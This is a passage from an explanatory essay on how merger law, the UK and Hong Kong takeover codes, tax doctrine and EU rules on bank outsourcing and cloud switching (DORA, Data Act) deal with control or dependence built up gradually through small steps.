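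The agencies can challenge old purchases as well as new ones. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled against the chemical company du Pont over a stake in General Motors that it had bought nearly forty years earlier. Du Pont could sell its shares, but separating 32 clinics would be much harder once a chain had merged their staff and records.

### Gradually taking control of a company

Someone who buys a few shares in a large company can usually sell them the same day. But a buyer who keeps adding shares may gain control, and the remaining shareholders then own part of a company that the buyer runs.

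Under Rule 9 of the UK Takeover Code, a buyer whose stake reaches 30% of the votes must offer to buy everyone else's shares for cash. According to Wedlake Bell's *Navigating the Takeover Code*, a shareholder who already has between 30% and 50% must do the same after any further increase. The 30% threshold applies to the buyer's whole stake, however long it took to build.

The buyer keeps the stake, so the other shareholders do not get back the company they invested in. As compensation, they get a chance to sell their shares at a fair price. The buyer must offer at least the highest price it paid in the previous 12 months.

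### Proving a plan or adding up the effects

| Rule | What counts together | Starting point | Result | Is proof of a plan necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-transaction doctrine | Steps towards one result | Position before the first step | Tax as if there had been one step | Depends on the test |
| Guideline 8 | One company's purchases in related businesses | Not fixed | Agencies may sue | They need a pattern or a strategy |
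| UK Rule 9 | Shares of one buyer, or of several acting together | Zero shares | Cash offer to everyone else | Not for a single buyer |

Rule 9 is the easiest of these to apply. Like a privacy budget, it requires only addition, and buyers can calculate in advance when they will reach the limit. A buyer who doesn't want to control the company still has to make the offer. The merger agencies have a harder job because they must show that a series of purchases harms competition, and companies can grow by acquisition for good reasons.

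A rule that requires proof of intent spares people who reached the same result by accident. But it rewards people who don't write down their plans, and it can't deal with harm that nobody planned, such as the closure of the railway to Ithaca. The interdependence test avoids some of this difficulty, because a court doesn't need a memo to see that a step made no sense on its own. However, it misses a series in which every step was worthwhile in itself, like the clinic chain's purchases.

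### Keeping a way out of a supplier

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), banks may hand critical work to an outside technology supplier, but they must keep a workable way to leave. The act also covers insurers and investment firms and has applied since 17 January 2025, according to PwC Legal's *Joint Committee of the ESAs Annual Report 2025* (2026).

The firm needs a documented, tested and reviewed exit plan for each supplier that supports a critical or important function. The contract must provide for a transition period during which the supplier keeps working while the firm moves elsewhere. Before signing, the firm must also consider whether it could easily replace the supplier and how much it already depends on that supplier. The second question concerns the firm's total dependence, so it goes beyond checking each step separately.

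The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, reported in *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) that 82% of the critical functions banks had outsourced at the end of 2023 were difficult or impossible to move to another supplier. Of these, 95% were also difficult or impossible for the bank to take back. About 78% of the outsourced critical functions were therefore at least difficult both to move and to take back. The ECB advised banks to weigh every new outsourcing decision against their overall dependency.

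Most of these cases count as "difficult." The ECB's *Outsourcing register* (2024), using 2023 data, found that 20% of 10,427 critical outsourcing contracts were impossible to bring back in-house, and that for 5% it was impossible to replace the provider. Both sets of figures predate DORA, so they show the problem the law was meant to address rather than its results.

The EU Data Act addresses a different obstacle: the terms on which customers can leave cloud suppliers. Its switching rules have applied since 12 September 2025 and cover customers in every industry. A supplier may require at most two months' notice and must then normally complete the move within 30 days. A supplier that shows this is technically impossible may take up to seven months, and the customer can also ask for more time. Suppliers may charge no more than the direct cost of switching, and from 12 January 2027 they may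 charge nothing. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to exempt many custom-built services under older contracts, which are probably among the hardest to leave.

A right to leave a supplier in three months helps a customer that has an alternative, but rebuilding the programs that depend on the old supplier can take years.

### Exit plans that nobody has tried

Banks already test whether they can recover from a breakdown, but these tests don't show whether they can leave a supplier. According to RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms*, a recovery test at the same supplier shows only that the bank can restore its services after an incident. In a forced exit, the bank might lose some of its access, have to rebuild its security controls and find that the new system does not exist yet.

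A more convincing test would move one service, or a full copy of its data, to another supplier and run it there for a week. The bank would learn how long the move took and which connections it had missed, but not whether it could move a hundred services at once. The test could also cause errors, so banks have reasons to test less thoroughly.

Neither ECB analysis gives the number of exit plans that banks have tested. Other evidence is indirect. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that 92% of banks in the ECB's 2026 review had cyber or technology deficiencies, and nearly three quarters received poor scores. A bank with such weaknesses can still have a good exit plan, but the figures give little reason to assume that untested plans would work. TSB's move away from Lloyds's system was a real exit, and it went badly despite years of preparation.

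Supervisors have started to look more closely at banks' dependence on technology suppliers. EU authorities have directly overseen 19 critical technology suppliers since January 2026, and the ECB plans to study banks' dependence on cloud suppliers, according to the law firm A&L Goodbody. The ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026) reports that over 90% of the banks it supervises use AI tools, and that outsourcing to digital suppliers makes banks more dependent on those suppliers.

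### Waiting, dividing the work and stopping just short

When a rule counts only recent steps, people have a reason to wait. Suppose a buyer paid £5 a share for 20% of a British company 13 months ago and now buys another 10% at £3. The buyer must offer to buy everyone else's shares, but the minimum price is £3 because only purchases in the previous 12 months count. In Hong Kong, Charltons' *The Hong Kong Code on Takeovers and Mergers* describes a similar limit of six months. A bidder who has bought at least 10% for cash in the six months before the offer, or during it, must offer cash to everyone. A bidder who bought the same shares earlier may be able to offer its own shares instead.

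Hong Kong also allows a shareholder with between 30% and 50% to add up to 2 percentage points in any 12 months without making an offer. The increase is measured from the shareholder's lowest stake in that period, so the limit rises as the stake grows. Someone who starts at 30% and adds 2 points a year can reach 50% in about nine years. Rule 9 has no such allowance, so it prevents this gradual increase without an offer, but it also requires an offer from a founder with 35% who buys a handful of shares.

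People can also divide the steps among themselves, so the Takeover Code adds together the shares of people "acting in concert", meaning that they cooperate to gain or strengthen control. The definition in the Takeover Panel's *Instrument 2022/6B* (2022) includes informal understandings. It also presumes that certain people, such as a company and its directors, are acting in concert unless they show otherwise, so the Panel doesn't have to prove that they privately agreed to cooperate.

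American courts have dealt with the same trick in family gifts. In Heyen v. United States (1991), a woman had given shares to 29 people in amounts small enough to escape gift tax, and 27 of them passed the shares on to her family. The court taxed her as if she had given those shares to her family herself. In merger cases it can be harder to reach everyone involved. The FTC sued U.S. Anesthesia Partners in 2023 over more than a dozen purchases of medical practices in Texas, along with Welsh Carson, the investment firm that had helped to create it. A judge let the case against the company go ahead in 2024 but dismissed the investment firm, which by then had only a minority stake. (The firm later settled with the FTC.)

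Exit plans can create a version of this problem without any evasion. Half of the money that large euro-area banks spend on critical outside services goes to 30 suppliers. If one of these suppliers failed, many banks would try to leave at once, and they might all be counting on the same few alternatives, even if each bank's plan had passed its own test.

Any fixed threshold also gives people a reason to stop just below it. If the owners of only 60% of a company's shares vote, a shareholder with 29.9% casts almost half the votes without having to make an offer. A lower threshold would catch this shareholder but would also force offers from many investors who do not control the company.

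Regulators need information to find harmful series, and harmless companies have to supply it too. In 2025 the FTC introduced a longer form for companies planning large mergers and expected it to take an average of 68 extra hours to complete. A federal court in Texas struck the form down in February 2026, and an appeals court refused the next month to keep it in force during the appeal, according to McDermott's *US M&A activity*. On the older form, buyers still have to list their acquisitions in overlapping businesses over the past five years, except those with sales and assets of $10 million or less. The clinic chain could therefore leave many of its purchases off the form, and if each deal was small enough, the chain would not have to file a form at all.
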